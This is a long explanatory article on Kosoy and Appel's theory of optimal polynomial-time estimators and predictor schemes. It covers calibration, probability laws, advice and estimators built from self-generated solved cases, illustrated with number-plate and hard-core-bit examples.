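2. Given a question, run Q and guess "yes" with a probability equal to the output. On that question, the chance of guessing wrong is then the distance |Q − B| between the estimate and the true bit.
3. The average of a distance is never more than the square root of the average squared distance, so the overall chance of a wrong guess is at most √(1/4 − δ).
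4. That is at most 1/2 − δ, so the guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ.

For instance, an estimator Q with an average error of 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time. This contradicts the assumption that B is hard-core, so no such Q exists. The guesser needs random bits to turn an estimate into a guess. It can only produce probabilities that are binary fractions, so rounding adds an error of up to 2^−k, which is too small to matter.

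One half is also the natural guess for whether a remote digit of π is odd, but for the hard-core bit we can prove, given the assumption, that no feasible amount of extra work improves the guess. The best estimate still depends on how the question is posed. Kosoy and Appel point out that if the question contains x instead of h(x), the bit is the same but anybody can compute it, so the best error drops from 1/4 to 0.

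"Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" describes its theory as complementary to pseudorandomness, the study of deterministic processes whose output looks random to any algorithm with limited resources. A pseudorandom generator produces such output, while an optimal estimator starts from a given deterministic process and calculates the averages of the random process that the deterministic one resembles.

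*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example from the study of risk scores, such as a patient's chance of surviving for five years. Suppose that every patient's fate is already settled, that half will survive, and that no efficient observer can tell the two halves apart. Then the best computationally feasible prediction is a probability of 1/2 for everyone. In the paper's general test, an examiner receives a patient's file with either the real outcome or one drawn at random using the predicted probability. A predictor passes if every examiner in a given class accepts the two kinds of file at nearly the same rate.

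This is Kosoy and Appel's betting condition in another form. Let A₁ be the chance that the examiner accepts a file marked "survived", and A₀ the chance if the same file is marked "died". The examiner's acceptance rates for real and simulated outcomes differ by E[(f − P)(A₁ − A₀)], which is the expected profit of an opponent who buys A₁ − A₀ contracts. A method for telling real outcomes from simulated ones would therefore let an opponent make money, and vice versa.

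Dwork and colleagues warn that a predictor can pass and still be far from the truth. For example, a predictor that always answers 1/2 is off by a half on every hard-core question. Their examiners, unlike Kosoy and Appel's opponents, have less computing power than the predictor. If examiners may ask for predictions about other patients, they can use the predictor to do calculations they couldn't do alone. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor may then have to be far larger than its examiners, assuming that counting the groups of mutually connected points in a network is as hard as people believe. Kosoy and Appel's opponents gain much less from such access, because they can already run the estimator.

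### Which laws of probability survive

To count as probabilities, these numbers should obey the usual laws of probability, at least approximately. Kosoy and Appel prove versions of five of these laws, each with its own conditions.

One is calibration, the property that about 70% of the questions given a probability of 70% turn out to have the answer yes. Kosoy and Appel's illustration is a room of 100 people in which you judge, for each one, how likely they are to be married. If you gave 60 of them a probability between 70% and 80%, then about 42 to 48 of those 60 should be married. For an optimal estimator, let α be the share of questions on which its output falls between two values a and b. The average true answer on those questions then lies between

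a − √(ε/α) and b + √(ε/α),

where ε is again a margin of the kind that the definition allows. The reason is much the same as for the betting opponent. If the estimates in a group are too high by c on average, lowering them all by c reduces the overall error by αc², and the definition limits that reduction to about ε. With ε at one in a million, the guarantee is within 0.01 for a group containing 1% of the questions and within 0.1 for one containing 0.01%. For a group of one question in a million it is worthless.

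The result requires enough advice to write down the size of the bias to roughly the precision set by ε. Kosoy and Appel prove it for any group of questions that an efficient algorithm can pick out, not only for groups defined by a range of the estimate. For example, if the questions are about numbers, the estimates must be right on average for numbers that end in 7, and for numbers whose digits add up to 30, provided such numbers are common enough.

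Calibration follows here because the estimator is compared with *every* efficient algorithm, including adjusted copies of itself. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which comparison with a narrower class fails to ensure calibration. Half of the cases have the answer no and a measurement spread evenly between −3 and 1, while the other half have the answer yes and a measurement spread evenly between −1 and 3. Logistic regression, a standard method, fits the S-shaped curve that does best under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. That curve gives a case measured at just under 1 a probability of about 81%, although only half of such cases have the answer yes. No S-shaped curve can be flat at 50% between −1 and 1 and then jump to 100%. The paper also proves that a predictor is close to calibrated exactly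 when no gradual adjustment to its outputs would reduce its loss much. For squared error, its measure of miscalibration is at most the square root of the available reduction, the same relation as before.

Additivity is the easiest law to prove. No number is both a prime and a product of exactly two primes, so the credence that a given number is one or the other should be the sum of the two credences. An opponent's profit against the sum of two estimators is the sum of the profits against each, so if both are inexploitable, their sum is too. The same argument covers any weighted sum with fixed rational weights, but it applies only to the betting definition. Someone who starts with two least-error estimators must first apply the orthogonality theorem and accept the square root it introduces into the error bound.

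The argument works as long as the two possibilities exclude each other on every question in the class, whether or not anyone knows that they do. A limited form of logical omniscience therefore returns. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, the constant 1 is a perfect estimator for whether a given even number above 2 is such a sum, and every optimal estimator must agree with that constant on average, whether or not anybody has a proof. Kosoy and Appel's theory allows uncertainty about individual questions but not about simple patterns that hold across the whole class. The theory defines the best estimator, but someone may have that estimator without being able to tell that it is the best.

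There are two natural ways to estimate the probability of L given M. One is to estimate the probability of "L and M" and divide by an estimate of the probability of M. The other is to restrict the distribution to questions for which M holds and look for an optimal estimator of L there. Kosoy and Appel prove that the two methods agree if the estimators are inexploitable and M has a positive probability at every size. The bettor used the first method. Nearly all primes have no factor of 2, 3 or 5, so the credence of "prime, with no such factor" is 0.063, and dividing by the 4/15 of numbers without such a factor gives 0.237. The margin of error is divided by the probability of M, so a condition that holds for one question in a thousand makes it a thousand times larger. The division can also produce absurd values when the estimate of M is close to 0, and the theorem requires cutting off results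 outside the possible range of f.

M need not be something an efficient algorithm can check. When M is hard enough to predict, the conditional estimate has a stable value even on questions where M is false.

The law for products needs the most care. In ordinary probability theory, two events are independent if the probability of both is the product of their probabilities, but using that definition here would make the law trivially true. Informally, two questions are independent if learning the answer to one gives an efficient algorithm no usable information about the other. Kosoy and Appel do not formalise this in general. In the simplest case they cover, someone draws two questions separately and asks for the product of the answers, which for yes-or-no questions means asking whether both are yes. Multiplying two inexploitable estimators then gives an inexploitable estimator of the product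 if one efficient algorithm can generate questions of the first kind and another, called a sampler, can generate questions of the second kind along with unbiased estimates of their answers. Kosoy and Appel compare a sampler to an examiner who sets a question knowing the answer, which the candidate cannot easily find.

Their proof splits the error in two:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

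An opponent who profits from the first part is exploiting P₂, which is impossible by assumption. To profit from the second part, an opponent of P₁ would have to trade in proportion to f₂, which they may not be able to compute. Instead, they can use the sampler to generate a second question whose answer they already have an estimate for, and use it in place of the one they were given. They would then be exploiting P₁, which is also impossible. The sampler's random choices can come from coin flips or from a fixed string supplied as advice, because at least one such string must earn the opponent as much as coin flips do on average.

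Hard-core bits satisfy the conditions, because anyone can draw x and y, compute h(x), and record the answer. The credence that two separately drawn bits are both 1 is therefore 1/4. If the second question is a copy of the first, the theorem doesn't apply, because the questions weren't drawn separately, and the correct credence is 1/2.

The estimates are unique in a limited sense. If P and Q are both inexploitable for the same problem, and practically all the questions have a length bounded by some polynomial in k, then the average of (P − Q)² is negligible. Suppose one opponent buys Q − P contracts at P's price and another buys the same number at Q's price. Neither makes or loses a noticeable amount on average, and the difference between their average profits is exactly the average of (P − Q)². Because the agreement holds on average over the distribution, P and Q can still give opposite answers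 on a particular question, as long as such questions are rare.

### Which class, and which distribution?

One objection is that the estimate depends on the choice of class and distribution, which the question doesn't specify. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference-class problem. Dwork and colleagues describe the same problem with risk scores. If patients are sorted into a few types, each probability has a clear meaning as a frequency within a type. But if the records include each patient's whole genome, every patient is a type of their own, so there is no frequency to report.

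Kosoy and Appel accept that the probabilities depend on the family of questions chosen. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post announcing their theory, calls the probabilities context-dependent because an optimal estimator assigns them to a whole family of questions at once, not to an isolated one. Kosoy and Appel can, however, limit how much the choice of family matters.

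Fixing a broad distribution removes part of the difficulty. The estimator doesn't have to choose between "odd" and "odd with no factor below 7", because calibration holds on every common group that an efficient algorithm can recognise. The time limit determines how finely to divide the class, whereas with Dwork and colleagues' types someone had to decide that separately.

The reweighting result covers changes to the distribution of questions. Suppose an efficient algorithm assigns each question a weight W(x) between 0 and some maximum, and the new distribution draws questions in proportion to D^k(x) × W(x). Given the same kind of advice as calibration requires, an estimator P that was optimal for the old distribution is still optimal for the new one, with the margin of error divided by the average weight. Two people who disagree about whether plates that end in 9 are rarer than others can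 therefore use the same estimator, because a plate's last digit is easy to check. The proof uses rival estimators that copy P on low-weight questions and switch to another algorithm on high-weight ones. These rivals are also efficient, so P already had to match them to be optimal for the old distribution.

Dividing by the average weight weakens the result for narrow classes. If the weight is 1 for numbers that end in 7 and 0 for the rest, the margin becomes ten times as large, which is harmless if it was negligible to start with. If the weight picks out a single k-digit number, the margin grows by a factor of about 10^k, which is enough to cancel any guarantee of the usual kind. The result therefore doesn't make the reference-class problem any easier for one isolated question. Weighting also can't extend the result to questions that the old distribution never produced.

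The other condition is that the weight must be efficiently computable from the question, which matters even when the distribution changes only modestly. In the hard-core bits example, suppose the person setting the questions draws x and y, computes the answer, and discards the question unless the answer is 1. This keeps half of the old distribution, so it takes about two attempts per question and no unusual computing power. On the remaining questions, the constant 1 is a perfect estimator, while the constant 1/2 still has an error of 1/4. The reweighting result doesn't apply because nobody can efficiently compute the weight from h(x) and y. For the same reason, nobody who receives the questions can tell that the distribution has changed.

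The estimate is therefore safe against anyone who selects questions by looking at them, but not against someone who already knows the answers. The bet on the number plate has the same weakness, so it matters that the friend has very probably never seen the car before.

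## Predictor schemes and the role of advice

An optimal polynomial-time estimator doesn't always exist, and one reason is that there is no largest polynomial. Suppose that for some problem the least average error achievable in k^c steps is 1/(c + 4). An estimator that takes k² steps then has an error of at least 1/6, but one that takes k³ steps can reach 1/7, and the difference doesn't shrink as k grows. The same is true for every larger exponent, so no polynomial-time estimator is optimal for this problem.

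Vanessa Kosoy's online posts of 2015, which came before the paper with Appel, address the problem of existence in two ways. *Quasi-optimal predictors* weakens the definition and gives a problem that has an estimator only under the weaker definition. *Optimal predictor schemes* adds a second parameter, the computing budget, and proves that every yes-or-no problem then has an optimal scheme. In a later post, *Reflection with optimal predictors*, Kosoy calls the scheme "much more important" than its predecessor.

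### The budget as a second parameter

A predictor scheme receives the question x, a problem size k and a budget j. The budget represents the time available, like the number of primes the bettor had time to try as divisors of the plate number. Because polynomial-time algorithms can determine whether a number is prime, Kosoy and Appel suggest a narrower standard of feasibility for that example, such as NC, the class of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

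Average-case complexity theory already had algorithms with two parameters. A heuristic scheme receives k and j, runs in a time polynomial in both, and answers at most one question in j + 1 wrongly. Its error must therefore go to 0 as j grows. An optimal predictor scheme only has to do about as well as every other scheme. For each rival Q it must satisfy

E[(P(k, j, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, j, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k, j),

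where the questions come from the same distribution D^k at every budget.

The margin ε must belong to a chosen family of functions that count as negligible. Kosoy's posts call such a family an error space, and the paper calls it a fall space. Kosoy and Appel require the family to contain the sum of any two members, every function no larger than a member, and 2^(−h) for some polynomial h. The last condition leaves room for rounding.

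P and Q may each run for more steps than the budget j, as long as their running times stay within some polynomial in k and j. Q's polynomial may be larger than P's, so a scheme that takes j steps at budget j has to compete with schemes that take j² or k × j³ steps.

### The best short program for each budget

Kosoy and Appel prove that every distributional estimation problem has an optimal scheme, for a suitable family of margins, if the algorithms may use enough advice. About log j bits are enough, where log is the logarithm to base 2. The scheme works as follows:

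1. Fix k and j, and list every program of at most log j bits. For a budget of about a million steps, that means 20 bits and about two million programs.
2. Find each program's average squared error on questions from D^k when it has j steps for each question. If the output isn't a number, treat it as 0. If it is outside the possible range of f, move it to the nearest end of the range.
3. Use the program with the least error as the advice for k and j.
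4. When a question arrives, run the program named in the advice for j steps and return its output.

The first three steps define the advice, and nobody has to be able to carry them out. Only the fourth step happens when somebody asks a question.

Kosoy and Appel call this construction "rather trivial". The harder part is to show that the scheme can compete with rivals that use more time. Suppose that Q takes j² steps at budget j, and that its program and advice together fit into 2 log j bits. When the scheme has a budget of j², its list contains all programs of up to 2 log j bits and gives each of them j² steps. Q is on that list, so the scheme's error at budget j² is no greater than Q's error at budget j. If e(k, j) is the scheme's error, then at budget j it trails Q by at most

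e(k, j) − e(k, j²).

This is the amount the scheme would gain by squaring its budget. The theorem follows if such gains are small on the whole.

The argument works only if the permitted length of the advice grows with the budget. Kosoy and Appel require that some polynomial increase in j doubles this length. Logarithmic advice meets the requirement because squaring j doubles log j. The theorem doesn't cover advice of constant length, since no increase in the budget doubles a constant.

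### Raising a budget to a power

Every program that finishes within a smaller budget stays on the list under a larger one, so the error can't rise as the budget grows. (A program that ran out of time might give a different answer with more time. The proof avoids this by comparing a budget only with polynomially larger ones, where a program with a built-in timer can reproduce the old answers.) The error also can't fall below 0, which limits how much a scheme can reduce it by repeatedly squaring the budget.

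The number plates illustrate the limit. Suppose a bettor divides numbers near 7.6 million by the first j primes and gives each number the best credence the results allow.

| Primes tried (j) | log log j | Average squared error | Gain from squaring j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.046 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| 256 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 65,536 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

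The gains add up to 0.051, the error at the top of the table. A larger gain at one budget leaves less to gain at the others, and squaring j further adds nothing.

These five budgets leave out most of the possible ones. Starting from 3 gives another sequence, 3, 9, 81, 6,561 and so on, with the same kind of limit. The second column of the table provides a way to add up all such sequences, because

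log log j^r = log(r log j) = log r + log log j.

On this scale, raising any budget to the power r moves it by log r, so squaring moves it by exactly 1. The sequence starting from 3 sits at 0.66, 1.66, 2.66 and so on, with the same spacing as the sequence starting from 2.

Write u for log log j and treat the error as a function e(u). The scheme's total shortfall against a rival that squares its budget, from position 0 to position U, is then at most

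∫₀^U [e(u) − e(u + 1)] du = ∫₀^1 e(u) du − ∫_U^(U+1) e(u) du.

Everything in between cancels, and the second integral on the right can't be negative, so the total is at most the average error over the first unit of the scale, however large U is. For a yes-or-no question, the total is at most 1/4 if the shortest programs include one that always answers 1/2. Against a rival that takes j^r steps, the bound is log r times as large.

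A rival's running time can also depend on k. If a rival takes k × j^r steps, it takes at most j^(r + log k) steps when j is at least 2, because k equals 2^(log k). The shift is then log(r + log k), which grows about as slowly as log log k.

This is the reason for the unusual family of margins in the theorem. A bounded function ε counts as negligible if there are a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every k,

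Σ ε(k, j) / (j log j) ≤ M log log p(k),

where the sum runs over all budgets j from 2 upwards. Up to a constant factor, 1/(j log j) is the length that budget j occupies on the log-log scale. The weights of all the budgets together have an infinite sum, so ε can't stay above a fixed positive number at every large budget. Kosoy and Appel give examples that show how slowly it may fall. A margin that falls like 1/log j counts as negligible, but one that falls like 1/log log j doesn't. At a budget of a million steps, 1/log j is still 0.05.

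The original condition in *Optimal predictor schemes* requires the average of ε over budgets up to φ(k) to tend to 0 as k grows, where equal lengths of the log-log scale get equal weight. This must hold for every φ that grows faster than all quasi-polynomial functions, those of the form 2^((log k)^m) with m fixed. Quasi-polynomial growth is not enough because the log-log scale up to 2^((log k)^m) has length m log log k, and the total shortfall can also grow like log log k, so the average need not tend to 0. If φ grows faster, the length of the scale outgrows the shortfall and the average tends to 0.

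Any margin that meets the paper's condition also meets the older one. *Implementing CDT with optimal predictor systems*, a post that came between the two, had already narrowed the family without losing the existence theorems. Under the older condition, √ε is negligible whenever ε is, because the average of √ε is never more than the square root of the average of ε. The margin therefore stays negligible when the step from least error to inexploitability takes its square root. Under the paper's condition, a margin that falls like 1/(log log j)² is negligible but its square root is not.

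### Near-optimal on average over budgets

A commenter on *Optimal predictor schemes* asked which budget functions g(k) make the margin ε(k, g(k)) tend to 0 as k grows. Kosoy replied that none do. The guarantee holds only for the log-log average over budgets, up to a limit that grows faster than any quasi-polynomial.

Suppose that at each size k the error stays at 1/4 until the budget reaches a threshold B(k), then drops to 0. At budgets between √B(k) and B(k), the scheme still has an error of 1/4, while a rival that squares its budget has none. This range spans one unit of the log-log scale. Any budget g(k) chosen in advance may fall within it, because a problem may have its threshold just above g(k). The gap affects the average less and less as the scale gets longer, because it covers only one unit.

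The theorem describes what happens in the limit and guarantees almost nothing at practical sizes. The scale gets longer very slowly. A total shortfall of 1/4 allows the scheme to trail by 0.01 through 25 successive squarings of the budget, which turn a budget of 2 steps into a number with ten million digits. If a rival takes k × j² steps and the average runs over budgets up to 2^√k, the guaranteed average shortfall is 0.18 when k is 1,000 and 0.11 when k is a million, even if the rival's program is short enough to be on the list from the start. Always answering 1/2 guarantees 0.25.

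Kosoy's reply mentioned one exception. If a problem has a perfect predictor, meaning one whose error is negligible, the predictor can be amplified so that its error vanishes once the budget grows fast enough. Kosoy also thought that polynomials could replace quasi-polynomials throughout, but only with extra assumptions about the model of computation.

The quasi-polynomial limit affects which questions remain uncertain. Kosoy and Appel show that if an algorithm can compute f in quasi-polynomial time, an optimal scheme must be practically certain of the answer. The algorithm fails only at budgets below 2^((log k)^m), which cover too short a stretch of the scale to matter under the definition. With m = 2 and k = 1,000, they include every budget up to about 10^30 steps. Always answering 1/2 was optimal for the hard-core bits, but the usual assumption about one-way functions rules out only polynomial-time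 attacks. If a quasi-polynomial attack existed, 1/2 would no longer be optimal for a predictor scheme. Kosoy pointed out in the same reply that quasi-polynomial time is still far below exponential time, with infinitely many levels of growth in between.

### Advice that nobody can compute

The existence theorem makes no assumption about f, so choosing the advice can take a lot of computation. Finding the best program requires comparing each program's answers with the right ones. With a limit of a million steps per program, running two million programs takes about two trillion steps per question, plus the work of finding the right answers.

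Kosoy and Appel suggest that advice can represent slow precomputation for an algorithm that is fast once questions arrive. The bettor's list of primes, prepared at home, would be advice of this kind. This interpretation makes most sense when there are far more questions of size k than anybody could store answers for, because one short program can then answer them all. Kosoy and Appel note that the interpretation works only if the advice is computable.

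The advice may not be computable. Suppose the questions are computer programs, and f is 1 for programs that eventually halt and 0 for those that run forever. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm computes this function. The theorem still guarantees an optimal scheme, but there may be no way to find out which short program the advice should name. The same applies to mathematical statements. *Optimal predictor schemes* proposes taking the true sentences of a formal logic as the set to predict, and for a suitable distribution over sentences the resulting credences approximately obey the laws of probability. So even questions that no known computation settles have optimal estimates in this sense, but a reasoner can't use the theorem to obtain them. Kosoy and Appel call such estimators "semi-realistic" because they are at least fast once they have their advice.

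Allowing more advice weakens the definition by admitting more programs as estimators, but also strengthens it by adding competitors that the estimator must match. Estimators that rely on long advice are harder to obtain. The best result would be an estimator that uses little or no advice yet matches competitors that use a lot. This is possible if a sampler can supply questions together with estimates of their answers.

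### Problems with no optimal estimator

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the questions of size k are the k-digit numbers, and the right answer to all of them is "yes" if the k-th program on some fixed list halts and "no" otherwise. One bit of advice for each size can store this answer, and a scheme that outputs the bit makes no errors.

An estimator without advice can't compute the bit, and it can't be optimal either. To be optimal, its error must be at most negligibly larger than that of an estimator that always answers 1 and that of one that always answers 0. At every size, one of these two has an error of 0. An optimal estimator would therefore have to be almost perfect at every large size, and it could be used to find out which programs halt. Always answering 1/2 isn't optimal, because at every size its error is 1/4 larger than that of one of the two constant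 estimators.

The general argument in Kosoy and Appel covers any advice of constant length. An algorithm with b bits of advice can only switch between a fixed number of algorithms that use no advice. An estimator that is optimal against each of these does worse than the switching algorithm by at most the sum of the individual margins, which is negligible. So an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice also matches algorithms with constant advice. If an algorithm with constant advice solves a problem perfectly and no algorithm without advice does, then no optimal estimator without advice exists.

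The problem doesn't have to be uncomputable. Suppose that the answer depends only on k, and that an efficient algorithm can generate questions of each size. An optimal scheme without advice would then provide a way to compute the answer:

1. Generate a question of size k.
2. Draw a budget j at random from those below a quasi-polynomial limit, with probability proportional to 1/(j log j).
3. Run the scheme on the question with that budget, and answer "yes" if the output is above 1/2.

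The budget must be random because the scheme is reliable only on average over budgets. A wrong answer requires a squared error of at least 1/4, so the probability of a wrong answer is at most four times the average squared error. Kosoy and Appel show that, with a high enough limit, this procedure is correct with probability at least 2/3 for every k. If no randomised algorithm can do that in quasi-polynomial time, no optimal scheme without advice exists for the problem.

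Translating one problem into another extends the result to harder problems. SampNP is a class of problems in which an efficient algorithm can generate the questions and every "yes" answer has a short proof that is easy to check. A problem is complete for the class if all the others translate into it. The existence theorem gives an optimal scheme for a complete problem with logarithmic advice, but such a scheme is unlikely to exist without advice.

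Kosoy and Appel leave open whether an optimal predictor scheme exists with constant advice. One does if the complete problem is easy on average, as in the world that the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo named Heuristica, but few researchers believe that we live in that world. If the problem is not easy on average, an optimal scheme might or might not exist.

### From circuits to short programs

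The schemes in *Optimal predictor schemes* are Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. The circuit can differ for each k and j, but its size must be bounded by a polynomial in k and j. The scheme in the existence theorem uses the best circuit within this size limit. A description of the circuit is therefore a form of advice, whose length can be polynomial in k and j.

The companion post *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* replaces the circuits with randomised algorithms that may use polynomially many random bits but only logarithmic advice. It also allows answers between 0 and 1, so the estimates can be expected values as well as probabilities. The existence proof and the family of negligible margins are nearly the same as before.

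At a budget of a million steps, the advice shrinks from the description of a circuit with perhaps a million gates to about 20 bits. The short programs are compared only with predictors that also have short advice, so a circuit with a large built-in table might still do better. A good method that takes 1,000 bits to write down also becomes available only when the budget reaches 2^1000 steps, about 10^301, while a circuit that describes the same method could be available at a far smaller budget. This delay does no harm in the limit, because 2^1000 is only at about 10 on the log-log scale.

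The number of candidates also falls. There are exponentially many circuits of size j, but fewer than 2j programs of at most log j bits. An algorithm can go through all of these programs in polynomial time, whereas an exhaustive search through circuits would take exponential time. If the algorithm has a way to score the programs, it can choose the best one while the scheme is running instead of reading its name from the advice. The post shows how to get such a score for problems with a suitable sampler.

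Reducing the advice to a constant length would keep the list short, but some of the laws of probability would be lost. With logarithmic advice, a single formula, based on the rival's running time and program length, limits how far the estimator can fall short of any rival. *Predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* notes that this uniform limit fails for constant advice. The laws for sums and conditional probabilities still hold, and calibration holds in a weaker form, but the law for products of independent answers doesn't seem to hold.

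Random bits matter more in the new version, which uses logarithmic advice, than in the old one, which uses circuits. A circuit doesn't need random bits, because its designer can build a good fixed sequence into it. Logarithmic advice, which might be only twenty bits, is too short to hold a long sequence, so the scheme has to generate random bits as it runs.

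## Learning from solved cases the estimator makes for itself

An estimator can find a good program without advice if it has a supply of questions whose answers it knows, and for some problems it can make that supply itself. For example, it can draw two random 301-digit primes, multiply them, and ask whether the middle digit of the smaller prime is even. A computer can find the primes in seconds with the Miller–Rabin test, and the estimator can then read the answer from the smaller one. Somebody who sees only the roughly 600-digit product would probably have to factorise it, and no published method can do that in a reasonable time on existing computers.

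An estimator for this problem can generate a few hundred products itself, test each short program on them, and use the best program on the product in the real question. Coin flips and a search replace the advice that identified the best program in the previous construction.

### Questions that come with their answers

Kosoy and Appel call a distributional estimation problem samplable if an efficient randomised algorithm, the sampler, can produce pairs (x, t) in which the questions x have nearly the distribution D^k and the number t is a nearly unbiased estimate of the answer f(x). Nearly unbiased means that the average of t among pairs with the same question x is close to f(x). The gap may be large for a few questions if its average over all questions is negligible.

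The second condition is harder to meet. In the halting example, the answer to every k-digit question depends on whether the k-th program halts. Anybody can draw a random k-digit number, but no algorithm can supply the answers, so the problem isn't samplable even though its questions are.

The recorded answers may be very noisy. Suppose each question x is a circuit generated at random, and f(x) is the fraction of the circuit's inputs on which it outputs 1. A sampler can draw a circuit, run it on one random input and record the output. If the circuit's true fraction is 0.3, each recorded answer is 0 or 1 and therefore wrong, but the answers average 0.3 over random inputs.

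Kosoy at first required every recorded answer to be nearly exact, and called problems that allow this generatable. The later version requires answers to be right only on average, so it covers more problems but gives less information. If the answers are exact, a sampler for f can also be used to sample f² by squaring each answer. This can fail if the answers are right only on average. In the circuit example, every recorded answer is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing and the squares average 0.3 instead of the correct 0.09.

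The sampler and the estimator must both run in polynomial time. *Average-Case Complexity*, a survey by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan, gives the usual reason for treating them alike, which is that in practice whoever produces the questions has the same kind of computer as whoever solves them. The survey also raises the possibility that some problems have hard questions that are too hard to find, so nobody ever encounters them.

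Samplable problems resemble the problems that complexity theory places in both NP and coNP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every answer has a short proof that is easy to check (NP covers the "yes" answers and coNP the "no" answers). With an exact sampler, the coin flips used to generate a question and its answer are such a proof, because anyone who has them can rerun the sampler and get the same pair. In the example with the primes, the flips reveal the two factors.

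Kosoy and Appel describe samplable problems as only "very roughly" an average-case version of NP ∩ coNP. A sampler may never produce some rare questions, and if its answers are right only on average, the coin flips that produced a question-answer pair prove very little about whether that answer is correct. Short proofs may also exist for every answer even if nobody can generate questions and proofs together in the right proportions.

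### Testing every short program

For a samplable problem, the estimator works as follows at budget j:

1. Run the sampler about (log j)² times, with new coin flips each time, to get that many solved cases.
2. List every program of at most log j bits.
3. Run each program on every case for j steps, adjusting outputs outside the range of f as before.
4. For each program, average the squared differences between its outputs and the recorded answers. Keep the program with the lowest average.
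5. Run that program on the real question for j steps and return its output.

With a budget of 1,024 steps, log j is 10, so there are 100 cases. There are 2,047 programs of at most ten bits, and running each of them on every case takes 100 × 2,047 × 1,024 steps, or about 2 × 10^8. At a billion steps a second, that is about 0.2 seconds. Making the cases takes extra time. In general, the search takes roughly 2j²(log j)² steps, which is far more than j but still polynomial, as the definition of a predictor scheme requires.

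Noise in the recorded answers doesn't bias the choice of program. If t is unbiased, then

E[(P(x) − t)²] = E[(P(x) − f(x))²] + E[(f(x) − t)²].

The last term is the same for every program P, so it raises all the scores equally. For the circuit with a fraction of 0.3, a program that answers 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21, and one that answers 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. Their true errors, 0 and 0.04, also differ by 0.04.

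Kosoy and Appel prove that this estimator is an optimal predictor scheme, with the same family of negligible margins as before, and that it needs no advice beyond what the sampler uses. If the sampler uses none, as with the primes, neither does the estimator. It still matches rivals that have logarithmic advice. As in the existence theorem, a polynomially larger budget puts a rival's program and advice on the list, and the search can then find by experiment the information that the advice would have supplied.

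### How many cases are enough

A bad program can get a good score by luck. For a yes-or-no question, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one program's score on s cases misses its expected value by ε or more to 2e^(−2sε²). The search picks the lowest of many scores, so all of them have to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one of N programs misses is no more than the sum of the separate chances,

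2N e^(−2sε²).

Learning theorists call this a uniform-convergence bound because it covers every candidate at once. If every program's score is within ε of its true error, the chosen program's true error is at most 2ε above that of the best program on the list. In the worst case, the chosen program's score is ε too low and the best program's is ε too high.

For 95% confidence, the possible error ε is √(ln(40N)/(2s)), where N is the number of programs and s is the number of cases. N is about 2j, so ln(40N) grows in proportion to log j, while s grows in proportion to (log j)². The possible error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log j).

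| Budget j | Solved cases | Programs | Steps in the search | Shortfall against the best program, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^10 | 100 | 2,047 | 2 × 10^8 | 0.48 |
| 2^20 | 400 | 2 million | 9 × 10^14 | 0.30 |
| 2^100 | 10,000 | 3 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^64 | 0.12 |
| 2^1000 | 1 million | 2 × 10^301 | 10^608 | 0.04 |

At a budget of 1,024, the guarantee is useless, because always answering 1/2 is never more than 0.25 worse than the best program and needs no search. Kosoy and Appel use twice as many cases for a yes-or-no question, but that still leaves a possible shortfall of 0.34.

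The bound is pessimistic, but lucky scores do mislead the search at this size. Suppose the answers are as unpredictable as hard-core bits, and the list contains the constant 1/2 and about 2,000 programs that answer 1/3 or 2/3 in patterns unrelated to the truth. The luckiest of these programs will probably be on the correct side of 1/2 in about 67 of the 100 cases. Its error on those 100 cases is 0.22, lower than the constant's 0.25, so the search chooses it. On new questions it is on the correct side only half the time, and its error is 0.28.

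Using about 226,000 cases would solve this problem by reducing the possible shortfall at a budget of 1,024 to 0.01. The search would then take around eight minutes at a billion steps a second. An earlier version of Kosoy's algorithm tested each program on j² cases, which is about a million here. The later version uses fewer cases and so needs fewer coin flips, which lets the theorem also cover estimators whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than any power of the budget.

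But extra cases can't improve the list, and ten bits are too few to describe a useful method. A budget of 2^100 allows programs of 100 bits, but the search then takes about 10^48 years.

In the limit, even (log j)² cases are enough. Moving one unit along the log-log scale of budgets doubles log j, which divides the 1/√(log j) sampling error by √2. The errors along the scale therefore behave like a geometric series with a finite total, so they count as negligible. The rest of the proof compares each budget with polynomially larger ones, as in the existence theorem with advice.

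### Agnostic learning and universal search

Choosing the candidate with the lowest average error on a sample is called empirical risk minimisation, a standard method in statistical learning theory. The agnostic version of the theory does not require any candidate to be correct, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the best one. Kosoy and Appel describe the optimality of their estimator as a manifestation of the main theorem about agnostic learning, with efficient programs as the candidates. Unlike an ordinary learner, which is limited to the examples it receives, their estimator can generate as many as it has time for.

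They also compare the algorithm with Levin's universal search, which runs all programs side by side until one of them prints a solution that passes a check. For a task like factorising, where a solution is easy to check by multiplying the factors, universal search takes at most polynomially longer than the fastest program that solves the task.

A credence can't be checked this way, because if a program returns 0.3 for a yes-or-no question, neither answer shows that 0.3 was wrong. The estimator therefore has to rely on the program's record on similar questions, as the bettor did with the number plate. Universal search stops only when it has a correct solution, but the program the estimator chooses may do badly on the real question despite a good record. Two runs with different coin flips may also choose different programs and return different estimates. The theorem limits the average error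 over both questions and coin flips.

### Missing and biased samplers

Many important problems may have no efficient sampler that can produce every question with its correct label. *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (2020) proves that NP-complete problems, the problems in NP to which every other problem in NP can be translated, have no such sampler unless NP = coNP. If one existed, the coin flips that led it to produce a question labelled "no" would be a short proof of that answer, and most researchers doubt that NP-complete problems have short proofs for every "no".

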